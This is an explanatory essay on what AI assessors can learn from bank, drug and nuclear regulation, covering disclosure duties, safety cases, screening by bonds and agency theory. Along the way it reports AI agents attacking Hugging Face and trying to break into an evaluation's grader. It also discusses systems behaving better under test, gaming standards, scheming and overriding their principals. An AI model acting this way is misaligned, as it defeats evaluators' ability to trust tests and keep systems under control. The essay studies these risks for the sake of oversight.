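# What AI assessors can borrow from regulators who know less than the firms they oversee

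## How banks, drug makers and nuclear operators are judged by people who know less

Banks, drug makers and nuclear operators answer to regulators who know less about the business than they do. The bank examiner has not met the borrowers, the drug reviewer did not treat the patients in the trial, and the licensing engineer has never run the plant. Regulators still have to make decisions that other people will rely on, and over the past century or so they have developed a few ways to do this.

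Assessors who must decide if an AI system is safe enough face much the same difficulty, whether they are regulators, outside evaluators or reviewers inside the company. Here, "developer" means the company that builds and trains the system, and "counterpart" means the party being judged in any sector.

### What each regulator decides

A bank examiner judges a business that will normally stay open after she leaves, so the outcome is rarely a yes or a no. In the United States, examiners give the bank a confidential rating, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one near failure, on matters such as capital, the quality of the loans and the competence of management. Federal agencies keep permanent teams inside the largest banks. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who wants the same arrangement for AI, says these teams meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow the daily running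 of the business. Beyond checking paperwork, they judge how well the bank's leaders manage risk, and they can compel the bank to correct any weakness they find. The bank's advantage over the examiner is mostly its knowledge of particular cases. For example, a loan officer knows that a loan that looks healthy on paper was renewed last spring because the borrower could not have repaid it.

A drug reviewer decides on a single product before anyone may sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI on the model of aircraft certification, calls this approval regulation, in which a firm may not market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The sponsor, the company that wants to sell the drug, designs and pays for the trials and submits the results. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then examine the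 data and approve or refuse the drug.

This regime grew out of a disaster recounted in *Certified Safe*. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. Its control laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked the toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison also used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, amendments extended the period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. A modern sponsor therefore knows a great deal about its product, some of which the reviewer won't learn unless someone seeks it out, such as why patients dropped out, how carefully a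 hospital kept its records, and which analyses the statisticians tried before the one they submitted.

Nuclear regulators both decide whether a plant may start up and monitor it for decades afterwards. In the United States, the applicant submits a safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that describes the plant, sets out the accidents its design must withstand and calculates what would happen in each. The commission's staff probe this analysis, ask for more where it looks thin, and grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has legal authority over nuclear safety, security and ordinary workplace safety at nuclear sites, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023). The operator still knows more than the regulator about the plant's daily running, such as which valve sticks, which repair has slipped to the next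 shutdown and how closely the night shift follows the written procedure.

Bank, drug and nuclear regulators employ experts, and they know less than the firms mainly because the firms hold the loan files and patient records and run the plants. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked US federal agencies on several measures, including the share of their staff with a doctorate. On that measure, the Federal Reserve was at the 99th percentile and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the 88th. A doctorate is a rough proxy for expertise, and many of the Fed's doctorates belong to research economists who never examine a bank.

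### Two gaps, and a counterpart that adapts

An information gap exists when the other party knows something the assessor doesn't. For example, someone selling a used car knows he once crashed it, but the buyer can't tell because the car has been repainted.

An expertise gap exists when the assessor has the facts but cannot interpret them as well as the counterpart can. When a mechanic holds up a worn brake disc and says it has to be replaced, the driver can see the disc but can't tell whether the mechanic is right. The car buyer only needed the seller to be honest about the facts, but the driver needs a second mechanic to interpret them.

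A strategic counterpart chooses what to show, or how to behave, based on how it will be judged. A familiar example is the motorist who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates once he is past it. The camera measures his speed accurately, but the police learn almost nothing about how he drives the rest of the time. A bank does the same if it cuts its borrowing for the last few days of a quarter, when it has to report.

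According to *Certified Safe*, Massengill had no toxicity result to hide because it had never run the test. Requiring the company to test for toxicity might have saved lives, but requiring it only to disclose what it knew would have saved nobody. This distinction matters for AI because developers are often unsure what they have built.

### The developer and the system

AI assessors deal with both the developer and the system itself. The developer's staff have seen the training runs, the failed tests and the internal arguments about whether to release the system. The system may outperform the assessor at the tasks being examined, which is an unusual kind of expertise gap, and it may behave differently when someone is judging it.

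Regulators designed their remedies for firms and for inert products, meaning products that do not respond to being assessed. A molecule acts on the liver the same way inside a trial and outside it, and a reactor's cooling pumps run no better on inspection day unless someone at the plant arranges it. Any deception in these sectors is by a person, and the remedies work on that person through the threat of a fine, a duty to report, or the risk that a colleague will talk. It is far from clear how any of these would affect a language model.

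In the summer of 2026, a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the agents also tried to break into the "grader", the component that was scoring their performance. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at his own company. Whether or not such a system has intentions in the human sense, assessors may find that its behaviour under test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The cause may lie in the system, without anyone at the developer having arranged it.

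The two counterparts also differ in what they can tell an assessor. *Certified Safe* notes that abilities can appear in new models abruptly and without warning. A developer that has not noticed such an ability can truthfully report everything it knows to the assessor and still be wrong about the system.

### The safety case

A regulator who writes detailed rules has to know enough to write them. The alternative is to set a goal and have the operator argue that its plant meets it. The operator makes this argument in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a reactor's safety case, the operator might claim that the core stays cool if the main pump fails. It would argue that two backup pumps run on separate power supplies and that either pump is sufficient alone, and it would provide test records for the pumps and drawings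 of the wiring as evidence. The assessor can then question a particular step in the argument, for example by asking whether both power supplies pass through the same room.

Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Healthcare, carmaking and high-rise building have since adopted them. Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems has grown since 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies.

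This approach appeals to a less informed assessor because the party that understands the system has to explain it. The drawback is that the better-informed party also writes the argument. When this goes badly, the result is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI work on safety cases uses the term without the method. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and follows the system until it goes out of service. The AI versions, they argue, mostly concern the moment of release and treat a system as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but they base their safety argument on engineering decisions made throughout development. All three write from the safety-engineering side of this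 dispute and could be expected to favour its methods. But their criticism is stronger when the AI system may act strategically, because clean test results are then good evidence only if the system behaves under test as it would in use.

### Proposals that borrow from these sectors

By the second half of 2026, the comparison had entered policy debate. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as precedent. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he reported that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Hughes proposes going further by creating a government office of AI supervision with its own resident examiners.

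Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, prefers the drug model, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for AI: Is the Idea Workable?* reports that Hinton said satisfying the FDA costs a company about a billion dollars and called such procedures the minimum for AI. In the same report, the analyst Alan al-Qarih objects that a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while an AI model is out of date in six months. This is an argument against making AI reviews as long as drug reviews, but a weaker one against requiring approval at all, since approval could be quicker.

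In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, with funding from the industry and oversight from the government. Under the plan, as outlined in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of sale in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body that month. How far a self-regulator can operate on its own is disputed. The law professor Andrew Tuch notes in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur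 de l'IA* (2026) that FINRA can draft its own rules but the government's securities regulator must approve them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts only a narrow role for such bodies.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would sort AI models into hazard levels, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside AI companies. Others look to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a precedent, which American operators founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and use to review one another's plants.

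### Studies that compare the regimes

Several research groups have made the comparison more systematically. *Mission critical*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, starts from the stated goals of UK regulators in medicines, food, finance, transport and energy. In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) extended the institute's work with three commissioned case studies, on medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. They asked the same questions of each, including what the regulation is for, how it works and who bears the cost of compliance and liability. They acknowledge that none of the three is an exact parallel to AI. They also conclude that regulators and independent bodies should develop the measures of safety, because firms can game measures they write themselves.

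*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine regimes, nearly all American, to determine who should do the auditing. The regimes range from the certification of airliners to the audit of company accounts. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, the firm's claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under a public body's oversight. Stein and colleagues infer that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff to do so. The study describes who does what but does not measure whether the arrangements work.

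Earlier writers had mostly chosen regulatory precedents for AI by intuition. To decide which regulators to study, Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy scored US agencies on five measures: how restrictive their rules are, how expert their staff are, how heavily they fine large companies, and how much their regulations deal with risk assessment and with uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency, which seldom features in the AI debate, came first. The Federal Reserve was close behind on percentile rank, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA were also near the top. The scores for rules come from counting words in the federal code, so they are useful for listing candidates, and the group insists that it isn't endorsing any of them.

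In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell ask whether the agency's approval regime would transfer to AI. They find several ways in which approval regulation fits advanced AI badly. The first is that a drug is a definite product, and it is hard to say what the corresponding product would be for a general-purpose model.

### Five remedies

The methods that regulators use against these gaps fall into five groups, here in the order in which an assessor would reach for them.

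1. A disclosure duty obliges the counterpart, by law or by contract, to report specified facts truthfully and completely.
2. Inspectors inside the firm watch the work as it happens; the AI version is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.
3. An independent test is one whose design, conduct or analysis the counterpart does not control.
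4. Adversarial review gives someone the task, the access and the incentive to find what is wrong with a case.
5. Liability makes somebody pay when an assessment was wrong and harm followed.

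## Working out which gap you face before choosing a remedy

An assessor has to work out what she lacks before she chooses a remedy. A disclosure duty is of little use if she cannot understand the documents, and even an excellent reviewer will approve a bad product if somebody has removed the bad results from the file. Four questions are enough for most cases, but in AI she has to ask them twice, once about the developer and once about the system.

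1. Does the counterpart hold facts that the assessor lacks?
2. Could the assessor judge those facts if she had them?
3. Does the counterpart adapt to the way the assessor judges it?
4. Can the assessor impose a cost that the counterpart cares about?

AI developers almost always know things that the assessor does not. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which a regulator can buy, take apart and test with the help of public science. Outsiders cannot rebuild the largest AI models, and trade secrets and confidentiality agreements cover much of how companies make them. She writes that most of what governments know about these models is what the companies have chosen to tell them.

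Assessors are more likely to misjudge their own ability to interpret the facts, since people dislike admitting that they wouldn't understand a file. In AI, the people who produced the file may not understand it either. Hadfield gives the example of a model that receives extra training on insecure computer code. It learns to write insecure code, but it also starts advising people who are unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman, and she says that nobody knows why. Giving an assessor every file on such a model would close the information gap but not the expertise gap.

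In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way for decision-makers to check their own understanding. Whoever signs off a system states that she understands it well enough for the decision at hand. To support this, she shows that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, she might have to predict, before seeing the results, which kinds of sabotage a monitoring tool would miss. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters. The group devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but has not yet tried them on real decision-makers, so it is unclear how well they detect bluffing.

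The questions about adaptation and cost matter most for the AI system. Unlike a drug, it may behave differently when tested, and it has no licence or money to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but nobody has established that the prospect of either makes a system behave better.

| Counterpart | Holds facts the assessor lacks? | Could the assessor judge them? | Adapts to how it is judged? | Can the assessor impose a cost it cares about? |
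|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes: the true state of individual loans | Mostly | Yes: it can tidy its accounts before a reporting date | Yes: orders, fines, loss of licence |
| Drug sponsor | Yes: how the trials ran, which analyses it dropped | Mostly | Yes, though the drug itself does not | Yes: refusal of approval |
| Reactor operator | Yes: the plant's condition and daily running | Depends on the regulator | Yes: it can prepare for an inspection | Yes: shutdown, loss of licence |
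| AI developer | Yes: training methods, failed tests, internal disputes | Partly, and the developer may be puzzled too | Yes: it can choose which tests to run and report | Partly: it depends on the law and on who enforces it |
| AI system | Possibly: abilities that nobody has found | Often not | Sometimes | Unknown |

The type of gap suggests which remedy to try first. If the assessor lacks facts that she could judge, disclosure and inspectors will help a great deal. If she could not judge them, she needs someone who can, preferably someone with a reason to find fault. If the party she is assessing adapts to her tests, she needs tests it cannot influence. And if threats cannot deter the AI system, any penalty has to fall on the developer.

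### Fukushima

A regulator's expertise can determine whether the regulator or the firm is really in charge. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese parliament set up a ten-member inquiry independent of the government. The inquiry held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Its 2012 report found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, had captured its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). A captured regulator has drifted toward serving the interests, or sharing the outlook, of the firms it oversees.

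The inquiry attributed much of this to NISA's lack of expertise. NISA knew less about reactors than the power companies and relied on them for information, so the regulator and the regulated had in effect reversed roles. The inquiry found that the regulators once told operators they need not plan for a total loss of power at a plant, then asked the operators to write the justification. The 2011 tsunami caused such a loss at Fukushima.

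Ignorance probably wasn't the only problem. The World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan outlet, quotes the inquiry accusing both regulators and operators of putting their organisations' interests above public safety. A better-trained agency with the same loyalties might have made the same decisions. But NISA would have struggled to challenge TEPCO's account even if it had wanted to.

A later, separate inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes a "homework style" of regulation. The regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them, and a pass mark guarantees that the plant is "safe". The commission contrasts this with the American nuclear rules, which it calls "objective-driven" because they leave the method to the operator, as a safety case does. Homework only covers dangers that the regulator thought of, which is a serious weakness if the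 regulator is behind the industry. But a regulator who only sets the goal must be able to tell a sound method from a merely plausible one, and so must an assessor reading an AI safety case.

### Learning from what a firm chooses

An assessor who lacks facts about a firm can sometimes learn them without inspecting it or relying on it to answer honestly. She offers the firm two deals, designed so that a safe firm will prefer one and a risky firm the other, a method economists call screening. Car insurers do this when they let drivers choose how much of each claim to pay themselves. A driver who expects no accidents takes the cheaper policy and agrees to pay the first $1,000 of any claim, while one who expects several pays more for full cover.

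*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out how a regulator could use this idea to set prices. Only the monopolist knows its costs, and if the regulator simply asks, the firm will exaggerate them to get a higher price. The paper shows that the regulator's best option is a menu of prices and subsidies under which each firm earns most by reporting its costs truthfully. A firm that reports low costs has to charge less, but it receives enough money to make lying unprofitable. In return for truthful reports, the regulator has to leave the low-cost firm some extra profit and let the high-cost firm charge more than its costs would justify, which gives low-cost firms less reason to exaggerate.

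From the mid-1980s, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the theory to a regulator who can see a firm's final costs but can't tell how hard the firm tried to keep them down. They proposed a menu of contracts, from a fixed price to reimbursement of most of the firm's costs. A firm that knows it can work cheaply takes the fixed price and keeps what it saves, while a firm with high costs prefers reimbursement. In both theories, the regulator learns something because the same deal is worth different amounts to different firms.

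For an AI version, suppose that a developer's chance of causing a serious incident in the next year is either 1% or 20%, and only the developer knows which. The regulator lets it choose between an inspection, which would cost it $10 million, and a $200 million bond, a deposit that it forfeits if an incident occurs. A safe developer expects to lose 1% of the bond, or $2 million, so it posts the bond. A risky developer expects to lose 20%, or $40 million, so it accepts the inspection. The regulator learns which kind of developer it faces without having to ask, and so knows where to send its inspectors.

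Any bond between $50 million and $1 billion will separate the two firms, so the regulator doesn't have to set the amount exactly. The risky firm prefers the $10 million inspection if 20% of the bond is more than $10 million, which is true above $50 million. The safe firm prefers the bond as long as 1% of it is less than $10 million, which is true below $1 billion. The range is wide because one firm is twenty times as dangerous as the other. If their chances of losing the bond were 5% and 10%, only a bond between $100 million and $200 million would work, and the regulator would need much better estimates. These ranges apply only if firms base their choice on their average loss. A cautious safe firm might pay for the inspection to avoid a small chance of losing $200 million.

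The scheme fails if a firm is wrong about its own risk. Suppose a developer's real chance of an incident is 20% but it believes the figure is 1%. It expects to lose $2 million on the bond, so it posts the bond and avoids the inspection it needs. The regulator can learn only what the developer believes from that choice. Massengill, which never tested its liquid sulfanilamide for toxicity, would presumably have posted the bond in good faith. A bigger bond doesn't solve this. If the bond were above $1 billion, the mistaken firm would choose the inspection, but so would every firm that really is safe, and the regulator would learn nothing from the choice.

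Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about taxes. In their model, a tax equal to the harm that AI does to others doesn't produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial under controlled conditions. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This achieves the best outcome in their model, but only if the trial is informative. If the system behaves differently during the trial than it would after release, the regulator can be as mistaken as the developer.

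Poor detection causes a different failure. If only one incident in five is detected, the risky firm's chance of losing its bond falls from 20% to 4%. It now expects to lose $8 million, less than the inspection costs, so it posts the bond, as the safe firm does. A bigger bond does help here. A bond above $250 million would make the risky firm choose the inspection again, provided the regulator knows how many incidents it is missing and the firm has that much to lose.

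The one-in-five figure is invented, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* does warn that serious incidents could go unreported despite the European law's duty to report them. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, it cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems (a library of software packages) and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

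### Fryer's proposal for AI

Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, wants to regulate AI with menus of this kind. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, he starts from the problem that a regulator often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the developer takes advantage of this. He thinks the sweeping rules in Europe and several American states may do more harm than good. He reports that some companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose more fairly on merit than people did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. But Fryer has an interest in the matter as an adviser, and his evidence concerns hiring software, which is very different from the most capable AI systems.

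Fryer's alternative is to let firms sort themselves by choosing between regulatory tracks. In a two-track version, a developer could either accept lighter rules in return for opening everything to a certified auditor, or keep its secrets and pay the full social cost of any harm it caused, whether or not it was at fault. Opening everything to an auditor would be a small burden for a safe firm but would ruin one with something to hide.

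In Fryer's version, the safe firm lets the auditor in and the risky one accepts liability, the reverse of the bond example. This happens because the audit costs much more to a firm that is hiding something, whereas the inspection in the bond example cost both firms the same $10 million. Fryer's version therefore depends on an auditor who can find what the firm has hidden, which brings back the expertise gap. It also leaves the most dangerous developers unexamined. That might be acceptable for hiring software, where a court can compensate people the software treated unfairly, but it is much harder to accept for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

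### Do more capable agents cause larger losses?

The regulator in these theories is ignorant in a very limited way. Baron and Myerson's regulator doesn't know the firm's costs, but it knows the range they fall in and calculates the best menu without error. An AI assessor, however, may face a system that reasons better than she does. In 2019 a dispute arose over how much worse this makes her position.

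Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how people might gradually lose control of a society run by AI. Systems would become very good at reaching targets that are easy to measure, such as reducing complaints to the police, while increasingly missing the real aim, such as public safety. Some systems might also come to seek influence and game any standard people applied to them.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that economists have studied this kind of problem for decades. They call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than it otherwise would, an excess called an agency rent, and the principal may get less of what she wanted. According to Hanson, these relationships become harder when more of the agent's actions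 are hidden, results are noisy, agents are hard to replace, and agents can coordinate with one another. Economists have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models assume that agents reason perfectly and still tend to predict modest losses.

Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers to manage the kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer advisers, and he suspects the child does better. He finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the amount delegated, so that someone who delegates more still comes out ahead. Anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

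Christiano answered that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that if the principal can't work something out, the effect is much the same as if someone had hidden it from her, and economists agree that hidden information causes losses. He also changed the example so that the king next door acquires cleverer advisers. The child is then worse off, because she has to hand over more and more decisions to her own advisers to keep up. Hanson responded that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't show huge extra losses.

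Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found only two papers that model a principal who reasons less well than the agent, after what they call extensive searching and conversations with several specialists. They don't explain how they searched, so others may exist. They attribute the shortage to economists usually studying the reverse situation, in which a capable firm exploits an individual's mistakes.

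They also asked Christiano whether his scenario requires enormous agency rents, and he said it doesn't. AI systems could grow rich on ordinary rents and later compete with people for influence, or even fight them. Agency theory can estimate how much an agent earns, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with the money afterwards. On this point the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

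Nearly all of these models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and this assumption matters more for an assessor. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example in which someone rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide. She expects it to capture and store the gas. She hasn't thought of a chemical reaction that would also reduce the gas but would kill everyone, so she may end up rewarding the system for causing that reaction. Garrett suspects that economists rarely study this problem because the conclusion is so immediate, and he warned against treating the lack of research as evidence that it can't happen.

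The models also usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, objects that Hanson's argument relies on institutions strong enough to stop agents from abusing their power. Carlier and Davidson accept that enforcement could fail with very powerful AI, but they expect people to stop using systems that they can't hold to an agreement. That seems optimistic, because people would first have to notice the problem, and a system that behaves well whenever someone checks could stay in use for a long time.

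Hanson replied that critics can always object that a theory rests on unproven assumptions, and that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their staff might do. If that ignorance explained many real failures, he argued, economists would have had good reason to model it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that agency theory predicts disaster, but Carlier and Davidson claim only that the existing models provide little evidence either way. On the question an assessor cares about, they seem to be right, because a model that assumes the principal already knows what the agent can do can't be used to estimate how much danger she is in when she doesn't.

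Hanson's list of difficulties may be more useful to an assessor than his conclusion. Carlier and Davidson point out that AI systems are easy to copy, which could increase competition between them and so limit their rents. But copies of one system might also coordinate easily, which is one of the difficulties Hanson lists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acted as a group. An assessor who treats a hundred copies as independent checks on one another could be badly mistaken.

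*Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task in which the interests of the principal and the agent conflicted. Both models sometimes overrode their principal's objectives. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. One task with models that are now several generations old can't settle whether capability makes the problem worse, but the result doesn't suggest a simple trend.

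More recent work applies the theory to AI agents with fewer reservations. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics of agency and the law that governs people who act for others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already described forms of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. If so, an assessor can already use economists' descriptions of the problem, but their solutions are harder to borrow because a menu of deals only sorts counterparts that prefer one deal to another, and nobody yet knows what an AI system would give up to avoid an inspection.

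## Requiring the counterpart to disclose what it knows

When the counterpart holds facts that the assessor lacks, the easiest remedy is to require it to disclose them. Whoever writes a disclosure duty has to decide what the firm must report, when and in what form, who signs the report, and what the penalty is for a false one.

The main American nuclear rule on disclosure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, requires whatever an operator tells the commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Completeness matters because a firm can mislead with statements that are all true. The operator must also volunteer, within two working days, anything it has identified as having a significant implication for public safety. An operator that sees a stain on the reactor but never works out what it means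 does not break this second duty, which covers only what the operator itself has recognised as significant. Separate rules on event reporting leave less to the operator's judgement because they list particular events that must be reported, such as an emergency shutdown. They have long required a telephone call within hours and usually a written report within 60 days.

American banks file a quarterly financial return, known as a call report, on a standard form that lets examiners compare banks. The chief financial officer signs it and directors attest to it, which makes it hard for any of them to deny responsibility for the figures later. Knowingly making a false entry is a crime.

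A drug sponsor's application to the FDA must include data on each patient in the main trials, such as the treatment, the measurements and the side effects. The agency's statisticians can then rerun the sponsor's analysis and check, for example, whether the drug still appears to work if they count the patients who dropped out as failures. If they had only a summary, they would have to trust the sponsor's choices about how to analyze the data.

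### When silence gives a firm away

According to one argument from economics, regulators may not need to compel disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Milgrom's in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose ten firms sell products of quality 1 to 10, one firm at each level. Each firm can prove its quality at no cost by publishing an unforgeable test certificate. Buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect.

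If every firm stays silent, buyers expect the average quality, 5.5, and pay $5.50. The firms at 6 to 10 can earn more than that by publishing, so they publish. Buyers now know that a silent firm is somewhere between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so they pay $3, and the firms at 4 and 5 publish too. This leaves the firms at 1, 2 and 3, whose average is 2, so the firm at 3 publishes. Buyers offer the last two $1.50, and the firm at 2 publishes. Only the firm at 1 is still silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

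As a rule of thumb, an assessor can treat a missing result as the worst possible one. If a developer publishes its scores on eight of the ten standard safety tests, she assumes that it failed the other two. This gives a developer with good results a reason to publish them.

But the argument assumes that every firm has a certificate and that buyers know this. In 1985 Ronald Dye considered what happens if some firms have no evidence to show. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that firms with bad enough news can then stay silent and pass for firms with no news.

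Suppose ten more firms join the market, again one at each quality level, but none has tested its product. Buyers can't tell an untested firm from one that is hiding a bad result. The tested firms at 5 and above publish, and the other fourteen firms stay silent. The quality levels of the silent firms add up to 65, with 55 from the ten untested firms and 10 from the four tested ones, so the average is about 4.64 and each silent firm gets $4.64. That is more than the tested firm at 4 would earn by publishing, and over four times what the product of the firm at 1 is worth.

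As untested firms become rarer, fewer tested firms can hide bad results among them by staying silent. If just one firm were untested, and it were of average quality, only the tested firms at 1 and 2 would gain by staying silent. A regulator therefore benefits from knowing who has run a test, even before she knows the result.

Requiring firms to publish every test result would expose those that are hiding one, but it would also discourage testing. Buyers would pay $5.50 for an untested product, so a firm that suspected its product was worse than average would do better not to test it. A disclosure requirement therefore usually needs a testing requirement too, as the Massengill case showed.

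The argument also fails if firms can lie without consequences. If the firm at 1 can claim to be a 10, buyers will ignore every claim, including the true ones. When nobody can produce proof that can't be forged, claims are credible only if firms are penalized for lying.

### Trials that nobody published

Drug sponsors have to report trials to the FDA whether or not a journal publishes them, so researchers can measure how much is missing from the public record. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and his co-authors did this in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They searched the journals for 74 trials that the FDA had reviewed, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

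The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner's group thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged 51% positive. The published reports also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set of trials did. The group couldn't tell whether this was because sponsors and researchers had not submitted papers or because journals had rejected them.

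Registration is meant to stop sponsors from hiding trials with unwelcome results. Before a trial starts, the sponsor registers it publicly and names the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. If no results appear, anyone can see that they are missing, and the sponsor can't pretend it never ran the trial. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few sponsors used it until the editors of leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. According to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), registrations then rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post basic results.

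Their paper, which has the same title as the first, repeats the comparison for four newer antidepressants and 30 trials. Journals faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs on a slightly different count. Six negative trials were never published, five of them on vilazodone. With so few drugs, one company's habits can change the figures a great deal. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect. They also report that the government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law.

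Registration also makes it harder for researchers to change what they are testing for after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials funded by an American public institute. The treatment improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. In 12 of those 25, however, some other heart-related measure improved significantly, so researchers might have been able to claim success in almost half of the later trials if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

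None of the earlier trials were registered in advance and all of the later ones were, so Kaplan and Irvin cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The later drugs may have been less promising, for example. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out the explanation that later trials used a harder comparison, since about the same share in each period tested the treatment against a placebo.

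Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials gave mixed results. In a sample of 425 trials, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, on new cancer drugs, found that registered trials were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. Researchers may have registered the trials they expected to go well. The antidepressant finding is stronger because Turner's group could check each article against the regulator's own file.

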